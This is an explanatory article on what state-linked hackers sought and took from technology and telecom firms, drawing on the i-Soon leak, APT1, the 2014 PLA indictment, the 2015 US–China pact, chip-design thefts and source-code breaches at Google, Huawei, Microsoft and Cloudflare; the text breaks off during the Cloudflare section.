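# What State Intruders Sought and Obtained in Breaches of Technology Firms

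## How can anyone tell what state intruders wanted?

A state intruder is a hacking group that, according to public evidence, a government runs, hires or directs. Since the mid-2000s, such groups have broken into technology and telecommunications firms around the world. Some copied product designs, some read executives' mail, and some used the firm to get into its customers' networks. Western agencies also carry out such intrusions, but outsiders know less about their operations.

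A victim can often work out how the intruders got in and which machines they accessed. Their purpose is harder to determine because only the intruders and whoever sent them know it firsthand. Everyone else has to infer it from what the intruders looked for and took or, in rare cases, from the intruders' own documents.

### What a technology firm holds

Source code is the text that programmers write and computers turn into a working program. A build pipeline is the series of automated steps that turns source code into the signed software customers install. An intruder who controls the pipeline can plant code in a product without changing the files that programmers read. A signing key is a secret number that its owner uses to sign programs and login tokens, which proves that they come from the owner. An intruder with a stolen key can pass off malicious software or a false login as genuine.

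An identity system decides who may log in to what. Large firms tend to run one for the whole company, so whoever controls it also controls much else. A managed service provider runs other firms' IT, so it has access to their networks. Telephone and internet companies keep lawful intercept systems, the equipment and records they use for court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service that reads those records can learn which of its own people the police are watching.

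Core intellectual property is whatever would let a rival reproduce the product: full source code, chip designs or, at an AI developer, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods (the unpublished code, data recipes and know-how behind it). The definition excludes credentials such as passwords, because a password only gives access and stops working once its owner changes it. It also excludes email, which mostly reveals people's plans and contacts, though a chip design attached to an email still counts. How often intruders have taken core intellectual property depends a good deal on how one defines it.

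### Who makes the accusation, and on what evidence

Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an intrusion. It can mean identifying the machine, the person at the keyboard or the party that gave the order. Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that each of these involves some factual uncertainty, and that naming the party ultimately responsible also raises legal and political questions.

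Investigators begin with traces such as internet addresses, reused code, language settings and the hours at which the intruders work. Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tied one set of hackers to a region by their regional tools, language preferences, targets that matched local events, network connections from the region, and activity that fitted the GMT+8 time zone. Several countries share that time zone, so such signs identify a region more easily than a government. Intruders can also fake them. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) lists planted false flags and borrowed tools among the reasons why attribution remains hard. In 2015 a group calling itself the "Cyber Caliphate" claimed an attack on the French television station TV5Monde and posted Islamic State propaganda, but investigators later blamed Russia. But US intelligence officials wrote in 2018 that almost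 all successful attributions came from the attackers' own security mistakes.

The public sees the result of this work in several forms, some more trustworthy than others. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) gives the fullest account of them in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*.

Indictments usually give the most detail. US prosecutors must show a grand jury probable cause, and they name people, dates and victims. They first indicted a state's hackers in 2014, when they charged five members of the Chinese military with breaking into companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. To charge someone with economic espionage, prosecutors must also allege that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. But probable cause is a low standard of proof, and the accused seldom stand trial because they remain in their own countries.

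A government can base its statement on intercepted messages or informants that no private investigator has, but it need not reveal any of this evidence. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands all hold that international law does not oblige them to publish evidence. A United Nations expert group that included China, Russia and the United States agreed in 2015 that accusations "should be substantiated", but did not settle how. When Britain and its allies blamed Russian military intelligence in February 2020 for attacks on Georgian websites, they published no evidence, though British officials said they were at least 95 per cent confident. A stated confidence level is useful, but readers still have to trust the agency that gives it.

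Security firms tend to publish more evidence that others can check, such as the addresses and malicious files they found. Governments have later backed some of their accusations. In February 2013 the firm Mandiant identified a Chinese officer whom US prosecutors charged fifteen months later. Firms also attribute breaches that governments don't, such as the theft of security-clearance records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which the US government never formally attributed. But Eichensehr notes that most of the private organisations that accuse states are American. The exceptions include the Chinese firm Qihoo 360, which has accused the CIA, and Russia's Kaspersky, which has implied that the United States was responsible without naming it. The public record of Western operations is therefore thin partly because most of these organisations are American.

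A company's claim that a "nation-state" attacked it deserves the least weight when the company names no country and provides no evidence that outsiders can test. The company may also benefit from the label, since being breached by a government looks less careless than being breached by an amateur. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't help establish the motive, because different governments want different things.

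### From an intruder's means to an intruder's goal

Once a sound attribution has established who the intruders were, working out what they wanted requires separating their objective from the steps they took towards it. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2017), makes this separation in its Cyber Threat Framework. One of the objectives it lists is to "enable other operations", so even a completed theft may be a step towards another operation.

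Stolen passwords are the usual example of something taken as a means to another end. According to the US Justice Department's indictment in *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, employees of a Chinese hacking contractor sent deceptive emails to more than a hundred accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency in October 2017, with links to a copy of the agency's sign-in page. The contractor wanted the passwords only to pose as staff and open their inboxes and files. The attempt failed. If it had partly succeeded, investigators might have found only a list of stolen passwords, and a reader could have mistaken the list for the goal.

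Four grades keep these matters apart.

| Grade | Meaning | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Sought | The intruders looked for it | Orders from a customer; search terms typed inside the victim's systems; the choice of people to deceive |
| Reached | They had access to it | Login records; logs of opened files and copied folders |
| Taken | They copied it out to systems they control (exfiltration) | Files gathered and compressed for removal, together with outbound traffic; copies that surface elsewhere |
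| Used | They or their customers later put it to work | A forged login made with a stolen key; a rival product built on a stolen design |

Each grade needs its own evidence. Files compressed in a hidden folder show that somebody wanted and reached them, but only outbound traffic or a copy elsewhere shows that they left the network. Traffic may reveal how much was taken but not what it was, since intruders commonly encrypt it. Search terms are the most direct evidence of what intruders wanted, but investigators have them only where the victim kept the right logs. Use is often the hardest to establish, because someone who reads stolen mail and acts on it quietly leaves the victim nothing to find. Theft does not prove intent, because intruders also take whatever is within easy reach. A company that finds no trace of theft may simply have kept too few records.

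### Tasking on paper: the i-Soon files

Outsiders rarely see the orders given to state intruders. The main exception is a leak from Anxun Information Technology, known as i-Soon, a security company founded in Shanghai in 2010. On 16 February 2024 an anonymous user posted more than 570 of its internal files, images and chat messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), published a four-part analysis of them, *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024).

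An i-Soon operation began with the customer's specifications. The company used these to choose a target and set goals, then assembled a team and tools, collected the data and supported the customer afterwards. Staff tracked the work in a ledger with ten columns, which BfV reproduces. The columns include the country, the type and name of the target, the size and date of the file sample, the type of data and the means of access. i-Soon sent the sample to the customer and delivered the full set if the customer approved. Otherwise, it collected other data.

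For one Kazakh telecommunications company, the sample alone came to 820 gigabytes. i-Soon also offered control of the operator's internal network and live queries of its users' call records. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering*, by the French security firm HarfangLab, explains that such records show who called whom, for how long and from where. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* likewise links the theft of telecom data to tracking individuals. In this case the offer was valuable for its information about the operator's subscribers, and hardly at all for the operator's own technology. Telecom operators made up almost a quarter of the targets in the ledger, and government institutions made up over 40 per cent.

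i-Soon's buyers were mostly local. Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* cites the analyst group Natto, which counted 120 agreements held by i-Soon's Chengdu office. Of these, 66 were with police bodies, 22 with state security bodies, one with the military, and 31 with other agencies, institutes, state-owned enterprises and universities. One former US defence official found no client at ministry level. According to BfV, the contract books contain plain titles such as "Data Purchase Contract".

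US prosecutors make similar claims in their case against i-Soon staff and two police officers. They put the price of a hacked inbox at between $10,000 and $75,000. They also give an example of a theft that would look pointless to someone who didn't know what the customer had ordered. i-Soon had broken into the website of a New York newspaper critical of the Chinese Communist Party. In September 2017 a police officer asked which internet addresses inside China had visited the site, and i-Soon sold the police a spreadsheet of them to help locate dissidents. An investigator at the newspaper would have seen only that someone had taken a routine visitor log.

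However, i-Soon stole much of its material without an order from any client. The Justice Department describes how employees took emails from the New York State Assembly in 2022 and then tried to sell them to several state security offices. BfV found a chat in which i-Soon offered clients material about NATO's secretary general, but the clients were not interested. The files a contractor steals therefore show what it hoped to sell, and evidence of what the government wanted has to come from what it ordered or bought. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, also cautions in Dark Reading's *iSoon Contractor Helps the PRC Hack Foreign Governments, Companies* that a contractor's past targets are a poor guide to its next ones, because it competes for bids and its customers change.

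The leaked i-Soon files are imperfect evidence. HarfangLab saw no sign of tampering but could not rule out that the leaker removed or altered documents, and it warned that sales documents may claim break-ins that never happened. *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (Krebs on Security, 2024) reports that the cache holds lists of access and data types rather than raw stolen data, although BfV found log files from Asian telecom operators in it. Other evidence supports the files. Researchers matched internet addresses in them to known hacking campaigns, and i-Soon employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating how the files leaked. A Chinese government spokesperson denied any link to the activities. The Justice Department (2025) announced its charges on 5 March 2025, but all the accused were still at large when *DoJ Busts Alleged Global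 Hacking-for-Hire Network* (Jackson, 2025) was published, so no court had tested the evidence.

### A small case: TeamViewer, June 2024

Most victims have no such paperwork. TeamViewer, a German company, makes software that lets technicians control computers remotely. On 26 June 2024 its security team noticed unusual activity in an ordinary employee's account. The company described what followed in its own bulletin, TeamViewer (2024), which it updated until 4 July.

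TeamViewer and its outside advisers wrote that they "currently" attributed the activity to APT29, also called Midnight Blizzard, but they did not mention Russia. The link to Russia comes from other sources. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) identifies APT29 as Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Tech.co's *Russian Hackers to Blame for TeamViewer Security Breach* (2024) reports the same connection. TeamViewer's attribution is stronger than one to an unnamed "nation-state" because it names a group and the advisers included Microsoft, but the bulletin gives no technical evidence that an outsider could check.

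The intruders reached TeamViewer's internal corporate IT environment. The company said they got no further, because it keeps the systems that hold its product and connect its customers on separate servers, networks and accounts. On 27 June it wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest" any effect on the product environment or customer data. By 4 July it said without qualification that neither had been affected, but it published no logs to show what justified the firmer claim.

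The intruders took TeamViewer's employee directory, which contained names, business contact details and encrypted passwords for the internal network. None of this is core intellectual property, since nobody could use it to rebuild TeamViewer's software.

The aim of the intruders at TeamViewer remains unknown. The public has seen neither their search terms nor their orders. A directory with passwords is useful chiefly for logging in as more people, so the theft looks like a step towards something else. Customers' computers would be an attractive target, since TeamViewer's software provides remote access to them, but the intruders could equally have been after mail or source code. TeamViewer reports that it blocked the account as soon as it noticed the attack and saw no suspicious activity afterwards. If so, the intruders lost their access before their actions could reveal their goal.

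TeamViewer reported no use of the copied data. It tightened its login procedures, worked with Microsoft to reduce the risk from the copied passwords, and began rebuilding the corporate network.

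## Did the 2015 US–China agreement end the theft of product designs?

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would steal companies' secrets online to help its own industries. The agreement did not end the theft, as intruders linked to China have copied chip designs and factory blueprints since then. It is harder to say whether the agreement reduced the theft. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins at Western companies around the time of the announcement, but the decline had begun more than a year earlier. The answer also depends partly on how much theft there had been before.

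### What APT1 took

The fullest public account of the earlier period is Mandiant's *APT1* (2013), which describes a single hacking group with at least 141 victims since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. ("APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security trade's term for skilled intruders who stay for a long time.) The victims included makers of electronics, satellites and information technology, but also organisations in law, agriculture and mining. Mandiant concluded that the group was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. It observed the operators logging in to their attack servers 1,905 times, and in more than 97 per cent of those sessions they used Shanghai internet addresses and computers set to Simplified Chinese.

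Mandiant could determine how long the intruders had access to 91 of the victims. They kept it for an average of 356 days, and in one case for at least 1,764 days, nearly five years. In most cases they kept stealing for as long as they had access, though they were not active every day.

The intruders took test results, system designs, parts lists, product manuals and descriptions of manufacturing processes. They also took price lists, negotiating positions, merger plans, executives' email, passwords and maps of the victims' networks. They copied 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation in ten months. Mandiant did not break down that data by type, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was designs. Mandiant extrapolated its estimate of hundreds of terabytes for all the victims together, because the intruders deleted their archives after sending them and few victims had recorded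 the outgoing traffic.

Mandiant had no direct evidence of who received the files. The closest it came was the case of a company in a wholesale industry, which APT1 broke into in 2008. Over the next two and a half years, the intruders repeatedly read the email of its chief executive and its top lawyer. During that time, news organisations reported that China had negotiated a double-digit cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant acknowledged that this might be a coincidence. If the stolen email did help China negotiate, the useful information would have been the company's bargaining position rather than a product design.

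### Designs and email in the 2014 indictment

The five officers whom US prosecutors charged in May 2014 belonged to the same unit. The indictment connects specific thefts to business deals and disputes, which Mandiant could rarely do. The six victims were five companies in nuclear power, solar panels and metals, and a trade union, the United Steelworkers (USW). None made software or chips. The table sorts what the officers and their accomplices allegedly took, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*.

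| Victim | Designs and production data | Email, legal, financial and network data |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | Specifications for pipes, pipe supports and pipe routing in its AP1000 nuclear plants | Email of senior staff about dealings with a Chinese state-owned company |
| SolarWorld | Production-line information and manufacturing metrics | Cash flow, costs, and lawyers' advice on a trade case |
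| U.S. Steel | None alleged | Names and descriptions of its computers |
| Allegheny Technologies | None alleged | Login details for almost every employee |
| USW | None alleged | Senior staff's email on trade strategy |
| Alcoa | None alleged | Thousands of emails and attachments, some about a Chinese partnership |

Only Westinghouse clearly lost product designs, and those covered pipework, far less than a whole reactor. At the time, it was building four AP1000 plants in China and negotiating with the state-owned company over terms that included technology transfer. The pipe specifications could have saved that company some engineering work, and the email could have shown it how much more Westinghouse was prepared to hand over.

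Intruders took both production data and legal advice from SolarWorld, at about the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese manufacturers were selling solar products in America below fair value. The production data might help a rival cut its costs, and the legal advice would help the other side in the trade case. At the other four victims, the alleged thefts had nothing to do with making a product. So the case that US officials presented as a landmark against commercial espionage is mostly about negotiations, lawsuits and further access.

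The indictment contains one rare detail about a customer. Prosecutors say that between 2006 and at least 2009 the unit assigned one of the officers to do programming for a state-owned steel company, including building a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. No court has tested any of these allegations.

### What the two presidents agreed

The official Chinese text, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), commits each government not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business information. But the commitment covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

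That last condition still allows a government to break into a company to learn about weapons, follow a dissident or prepare a route into the systems of the company's customers. It may also copy a chip design if the design is for its armed forces. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) notes that the agreement also did not cover government secrets held by private contractors. The word "knowingly" is another difficulty, because a ministry can buy stolen files from a contractor without asking where they came from.

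Rennack and Theohary's *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* lists the other main undertakings: to answer requests for help with investigations, to promote rules for how states behave online, and to hold regular high-level talks. The two sides also planned a hotline. They set up no inspections and named no penalty for a breach, though Obama kept the option of sanctions. The American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), records Obama calling the agreement progress and then asking whether actions would follow the words. Obama also said Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

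### How far did break-ins fall?

The main evidence of a decline comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye. The report covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 cases from early 2013 to mid-2016 in which one of these groups had entered a victim's network from outside, 182 of them in the United States. The cases came from FireEye's monitoring service, data from its products, and investigations by Mandiant, which FireEye owned by then.

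FireEye then plotted how many of the intrusions were active each month, showing a fall from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the fall at 90 per cent in two years and says American security executives and government advisers thought Beijing was keeping its promise.

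The fall is too large to dismiss, but the count has weaknesses. FireEye could see mainly its own customers, and a customer that had already removed one group was presumably harder to enter again. The count is also least reliable for the last months, because a group that stays in a network for a year on average, as APT1 did, may go unnoticed for most of that time. Some intrusions from the spring of 2016 had probably not been discovered when FireEye published in June. This delay can't explain the drop in late 2014, though, because FireEye had well over a year to find intrusions from that period.

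Counting break-ins also gives one that finds nothing the same weight as one that takes the designs for a product line. FireEye described ten examples from the months around and after the agreement. Three groups entered four companies that make semiconductors or chemicals for them, but FireEye saw no data leave. At an American high-tech company, intruders packaged data on navigation software, probably to remove it. At a software company, a group that had packaged navigation files in 2014 came back in early 2016, looked at files from the same project and transferred nothing. FireEye did not report seeing a product design leave in any of the ten cases. This evidence shows only that the intruders still wanted designs and could reach some of them.

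CrowdStrike, a rival firm, reported within weeks of the agreement that China was ignoring it. CrowdStrike's software had blocked break-ins at five American technology companies and two pharmaceutical ones, and the firm thought the break-ins would mainly have yielded trade secrets. Addady (2015) counts 11 attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline, the first on the day after the announcement, while Xi was still in the country. But all the attempts failed, so CrowdStrike had to infer the motive from the choice of victims. Menn quotes a FireEye spokesman who called it premature to describe the activity as economic espionage. Also, if Beijing did order the groups to stop, three weeks was very little time for the order to reach all of them.

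Stronger evidence came from a criminal case in November 2017, when US prosecutors charged three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the satellite-positioning company Trimble. The alleged purpose was commercial advantage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. According to the indictment, the men stole hundreds of files from Trimble between December 2015 and March 2016, months after the agreement, and these files would have helped a competitor develop a similar product. Security researchers had linked Boyusec to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, but prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft.

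A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, accused China of violating the agreement, telling a conference that it was "well beyond the bounds" of what it had promised. Reuters reported that he also said the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015. Bloomberg quotes him as saying that behaviour had worsened over the past year, with hackers based in China, and sometimes the government itself, trying again to steal intellectual property. Joyce gave no figures, but his account fits the private evidence, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the earlier improvement.

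### Why they fell

The decline began in mid-2014, so the agreement cannot have started it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit in September 2015 and suggested that Beijing may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. The agreement may then have helped keep the numbers low for a while, but several other things might also have kept them low.

Xi's reorganisation of the military is one possible explanation for the decline. He wanted central control over hacking units, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private business, which gave those selling stolen designs on the side good reason to stop. But the largest step, which put the military's cyber forces under a new Strategic Support Force, came on 31 December 2015, even later than the agreement. Only the campaign and the earlier reforms could therefore have set off the decline.

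Exposure and prosecution fit the dates better. Mandiant published its report in February 2013, and the five officers were indicted in May 2014, just before the numbers began to fall. FireEye gives weight to both, along with the reforms. The timing suggests that exposure and prosecution contributed, but this is a single sequence of events, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows which events mattered to its officials.

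A third explanation is that the work passed from easily detected military units to stealthier groups under the Ministry of State Security. US charges partly support this. The 2014 defendants were soldiers, while the best-known cases from 2018 onwards concern the ministry's intelligence officers and contractors working with them. These cases include the group behind Cloud Hopper, which reached companies through their IT suppliers. However, prosecutors trace some of that group's activity back to 2006. The ministry's hackers had been active all along, so they may have become more visible only because the soldiers stopped.

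Better concealment would also reduce the number of detected breaches. The Council on Foreign Relations raises the possibility that Beijing always meant to continue commercial espionage and wanted only to stop getting caught. CrowdStrike's *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* (2017) describes Chinese intruders who no longer copied whatever they could find, but searched for specific words, such as "china" and "cyber", and went after the messages of specific experts. The victims were think tanks and campaigning groups, so this is only indirect evidence about technology firms. If intruders at chip companies became equally selective, they could have broken in much less often and still taken the most important designs.

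Military hacking for commercial ends probably shrank under pressure from Washington and from Xi himself, while more disciplined groups with closer ties to state intelligence continued. This change was probably well under way by the time the agreement was reached.

### Chip designs and blueprints since 2017

The clearest thefts after the agreement involve semiconductors. In 2020 the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft described a group it called Chimera, which had broken into at least seven chip companies in Taiwan during 2018 and 2019. The intruders altered the memory of the servers that check logins so that one extra password would open any account. They sought chip designs, documents about chips, software development kits and source code. CyCraft linked the group to mainland China but did not name the victims.

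In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chimera had also been inside NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 until early 2020, and had taken chip designs and email. The intruders had started with employees' login details from earlier leaks at other companies. NXP confirmed a theft of intellectual property but said it had suffered no material damage, because the designs were too complex to reproduce easily from the stolen data. Although the company has an obvious interest in saying so, the point is reasonable, since a chip factory also needs equipment, suppliers and years of practice.

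In 2022 Cybereason, an American-Israeli security firm, reported the widest of these campaigns, which it called Operation CuckooBees. The intruders had been inside technology and manufacturing companies in North America, Europe and Asia since at least 2019. Cybereason attributed the operation, with "moderate-to-high" confidence, to Winnti, a group that works for Chinese state interests. It estimated that the intruders had taken hundreds of gigabytes of data, including blueprints, diagrams, formulas and manufacturing data. It named no victims, so outsiders cannot check whether any of them lost a complete design.

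In July 2025 the email-security company Proofpoint reported that three China-aligned groups had targeted Taiwan's chip industry, mostly between March and June of that year. One posed as graduate students looking for work and sent infected job applications to recruitment staff. Another wrote to investment analysts who cover the industry, who know a good deal about companies' plans and finances but are unlikely to have circuit diagrams. Proofpoint published the lures and the malicious software but did not report any theft of designs.

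These cases show that intruders kept looking for designs after the agreement and took some from NXP. They don't show whether the intruders broke the agreement, because chips matter to armed forces as well as to phone makers.

### From a stolen design to a product

No public case shows, to the standard of a court, that a state intruder stole a design from a technology firm by hacking and that a rival then built a product from it. CrowdStrike came close in 2019, when it argued that a Chinese jet engine had very probably benefited from years of hacking at foreign aerospace suppliers. But it conceded that it could not call the engine a copy without access to the engineering specifications.

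The difficulty is clearer when compared with a case where proof exists. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, supplied the control software for wind turbines built by the Chinese manufacturer Sinovel. In 2011 Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary. He copied the source code and adapted it so that Sinovel could run its turbines without paying for more software. A US jury convicted Sinovel of stealing trade secrets in January 2018. The jury had seen messages between Karabasevic and Sinovel's staff, and investigators had found software made from the stolen code running in turbines in Massachusetts.

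In the Sinovel case, the court could trace the code from the person who took it to the company that asked for it, and then to a finished product that experts could examine. Hacking cases seldom go to trial, and the victim rarely learns who received the files. A manufacturer that learns from a stolen design and then draws its own leaves even less evidence. The absence of proven cases is therefore weak evidence of how often such designs have been useful. The jury also did not find that the Chinese government had directed Sinovel, so the verdict proves that a company used stolen code but not that a state was involved.

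### China's denials and its own accusations

China has consistently denied stealing trade secrets. Its Defence Ministry called such accusations "unprofessional and groundless" in January 2013, shortly before Mandiant named Unit 61398. Xi said at the White House in 2015 that China strongly opposed the theft of commercial secrets, and the Foreign Ministry repeated this when CrowdStrike published its findings a few weeks later.

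China has since made the same charge against the United States. In December 2024 its national computer emergency team, CNCERT, said that American intruders had attacked two Chinese technology organisations. According to CNCERT, the intruders entered an advanced materials research institute through a document-management system in August 2024, used the system's update server to infect more than 270 computers, and stole a large quantity of trade secrets and intellectual property. They also allegedly took over a mail server from May 2023 at a large smart energy and digital information company and read its email.

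CNCERT followed with technical reports in January 2025. It observed that the intruders at the institute were active mainly during the American working day, which is weak evidence on its own. It named no agency or person and did not claim that an American company had received the files.

That omission matters because Washington distinguishes between spying for national security and spying for commercial gain. Obama said in 2015 that the US government "does not engage in cyber economic espionage for commercial gain". By this standard, American agencies may break into a foreign technology company for national security reasons, so long as they do not pass its secrets to American competitors. A theft of research on advanced materials could serve either purpose. FireEye met the same problem with the navigation technology that Chinese groups kept looking for, which could be useful to a navy or a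 manufacturer. Its analysts concluded that they could not classify such thefts without knowing how the data was eventually used.

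## What source code was taken, and what was it used for?

A stolen chip design is useful mainly to someone who wants to make chips. Source code can likewise help a rival copy a product, but hackers can also read it to find flaws in a program and then break into the computers that run it. They may need only a few well-chosen files to do this.

State intruders, or groups their victims believed were state intruders, have copied source code from Google, Microsoft and F5, and at least had access to it at Huawei and Cloudflare. In cases with evidence of their purpose, they mostly seem to have wanted the code to help them get into other systems. No public case proves that an intruder used stolen code to break in somewhere or build a competing product.

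### How code leads to a way in

Customers normally receive software as machine instructions, without the names and comments that programmers write for one another. Someone looking for flaws can study those instructions to reconstruct what each part does. They can also feed the program malformed data until it crashes, then work out why. Outsiders regularly find serious flaws in these ways, but it can take months.

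With the source code, someone hunting for flaws can start where the program accepts data before checking a password. They can then follow that data to operations that programmers often get wrong, such as copying it into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits. Data that doesn't fit spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who controls what spills over can sometimes make the program run commands. The hunter can also build a test version of the program, feed it malformed data and see which line fails. They still have to write an exploit (the working attack) and get it past the protections on a real machine, but the source code helps less with those steps.

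Part of the Windows 2000 source code leaked onto the internet in February 2004. Within days someone published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5 that they had found by reading the leaked file for handling bitmap images.

A firm's private record of unfixed flaws saves a thief even more work. An entry typically describes where the flaw is and how to trigger it, so the thief can go straight to writing the exploit. The record loses value as the firm fixes the flaws and customers install the fixes, which gives the thief a reason to use it quickly.

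Code may also contain passwords. Programmers sometimes write a password or access token into a program so that it can log in to a database, then forget the password is there. A repository, where a firm stores its code, usually keeps every earlier version, so a password deleted years ago may still be there. An intruder searches for words such as "secret" or "token" and tries any passwords or tokens found.

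Besides the source code, someone copying a product needs the build tools, components from other companies, tests that show whether the program works, and engineers who understand why the code was written as it was. Some products also need special hardware, and an online service needs data centres and people to run them. Meanwhile, the original maker keeps improving its own version. A copier would therefore probably take whole repositories, along with manuals and build instructions. Theft of only part of the code fits a search for flaws or passwords better, though a rival might want to copy a single feature.

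### Google and the other victims of Operation Aurora

In *A new approach to China*, a blog post of 12 January 2010, Google reported that an attack from China, discovered in mid-December, had resulted in "the theft of intellectual property". It did not say what was stolen. Google said that "a primary goal" had been to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but it believed the intruders had failed. They had reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date of creation. Google also found that outsiders were routinely reading the mail of dozens of other activists, but those outsiders had probably got in by tricking the users or infecting their computers.

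In April 2010, The New York Times reported, citing a person with direct knowledge of the investigation, that the intruders had stolen code for Gaia, the system through which users logged in to Gmail and other Google services. An employee in China had clicked on a link in an instant message, which let the intruders into that person's computer. From there they reached the computers of software developers at Google's California headquarters, and then the source code repository. They did not appear to have taken any users' passwords.

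If the newspaper's source was right, the theft fits fairly well with the attempt on Gmail. A flaw in the login system might have let the intruders into any account they chose, while a rival search company would have gained little from knowing how Google checked passwords. But this is an inference from the choice of code. Nobody has publicly connected the stolen code to a later break-in at Google, which began strengthening its systems as soon as it discovered the theft.

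Google counted at least twenty other large companies among the targets, in finance, media and chemicals as well as technology, and in March it updated the count to more than twenty in the United States alone. Most of these companies said nothing publicly, but Adobe, which makes Photoshop and at that time made the Flash video player, announced on the same day as Google that intruders had attacked its network. Adobe said it had no evidence that they had obtained sensitive information.

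The security firm McAfee, which named the campaign Operation Aurora, studied how several of the victims stored their code. In a March 2010 paper, it described repositories with weak default settings, including one popular product that sent data unencrypted and let strangers create accounts. Dmitri Alperovitch, then at McAfee, told Wired that companies had never thought about securing these systems, although the systems held some of the companies' most valuable property. An intruder who reached a repository could have altered the code as well as copied it. McAfee's findings show that the intruders looked for code at more than one company, but there is no public list of what they took.

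The evidence suggests but does not prove that the Chinese government was behind the attack. Google said the attack originated in China but did not directly accuse the state. The day after the announcement, Villeneuve (2010) wrote in *Google's New Approach* that it was unclear whether the government was responsible. A US diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks later that year cited a Chinese contact who said the Politburo had directed the intrusion, but this is a secondhand claim from one person. The choice of targets is better evidence, because few people outside a government would want to read the mail of so many activists. Former US officials later said that the intruders had also reached Google's records of surveillance orders, which also suggests an intelligence service.

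### The NSA at Huawei

The clearest statement of why a state wanted source code comes from the United States. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel published details of a National Security Agency (NSA) operation against Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The documents are the NSA's own, so the attribution is unusually strong.

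The NSA ran the operation to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese military and to learn how to break into the equipment Huawei sold. Its analysts noted that many of their targets communicated over Huawei products. Some countries that avoided buying American equipment were Huawei customers, so a way into its routers and switches would also give the NSA access to their networks.

According to Der Spiegel, the NSA copied a list of more than 1,400 Huawei customers and internal training material for engineers. It also gained access to the company's email archive, including messages from the founder, Ren Zhengfei, and to the source code of individual products. The newspapers did not publish any file listing the code, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered complete products. They also did not show that the NSA used the code to break into any particular customer. Given the effort the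 agency made, it is reasonable to guess that it used the code, but the documents prove only its purpose and its access.

A White House spokeswoman denied to the New York Times that such spying served American companies, and Obama did the same in 2015. Nothing in the published documents contradicts them. Huawei's American competitors would have found its customer list valuable, but there is no sign that they received it. In September 2023, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of entering servers at Huawei's headquarters in 2009 and monitoring them afterwards. This adds little evidence, since the newspapers had reported much the same nine years earlier.

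### What the intruders searched for at Microsoft and Cloudflare

Two American companies have published, at least in outline, what their intruders searched for. Microsoft discovered in December 2020 that it was a victim of the campaign in which intruders hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds. The US government attributed that campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021.

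Microsoft published its final account on 18 February 2021. The intruders had first viewed a source code file in late November and kept trying to get back in until early January. In nearly all the repositories they entered, they viewed only a few files, found by searching. They went further in a small number and downloaded code from some of those. Microsoft described the downloads as small subsets of the components of Azure (its cloud service), Intune (its system for managing company devices) and Exchange (its mail server). The Azure code included security and identity components. The intruders did not reach all the repositories for any single product.

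Microsoft wrote that the intruders' search terms showed they were looking for secrets, meaning passwords and keys. It checked current and old versions of the code and found no working credentials for its live systems. Public evidence of intent is rarely better than this account, though Microsoft did not publish the search terms and has an interest in describing the loss as small. Someone who wants only passwords has no obvious reason to download parts of a mail server's source code, so the intruders may also have wanted to study it. The same group, by then known as Midnight Blizzard, reached some of Microsoft's code again in 2024 after stealing email that contained passwords.

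Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, gave a more exact account in February 2024. The intruder got in during November 2023 with one access token and three account credentials stolen a month earlier from Okta, Cloudflare's login supplier. Cloudflare had changed thousands of credentials after the Okta theft but missed these four because it wrongly believed they were unused.

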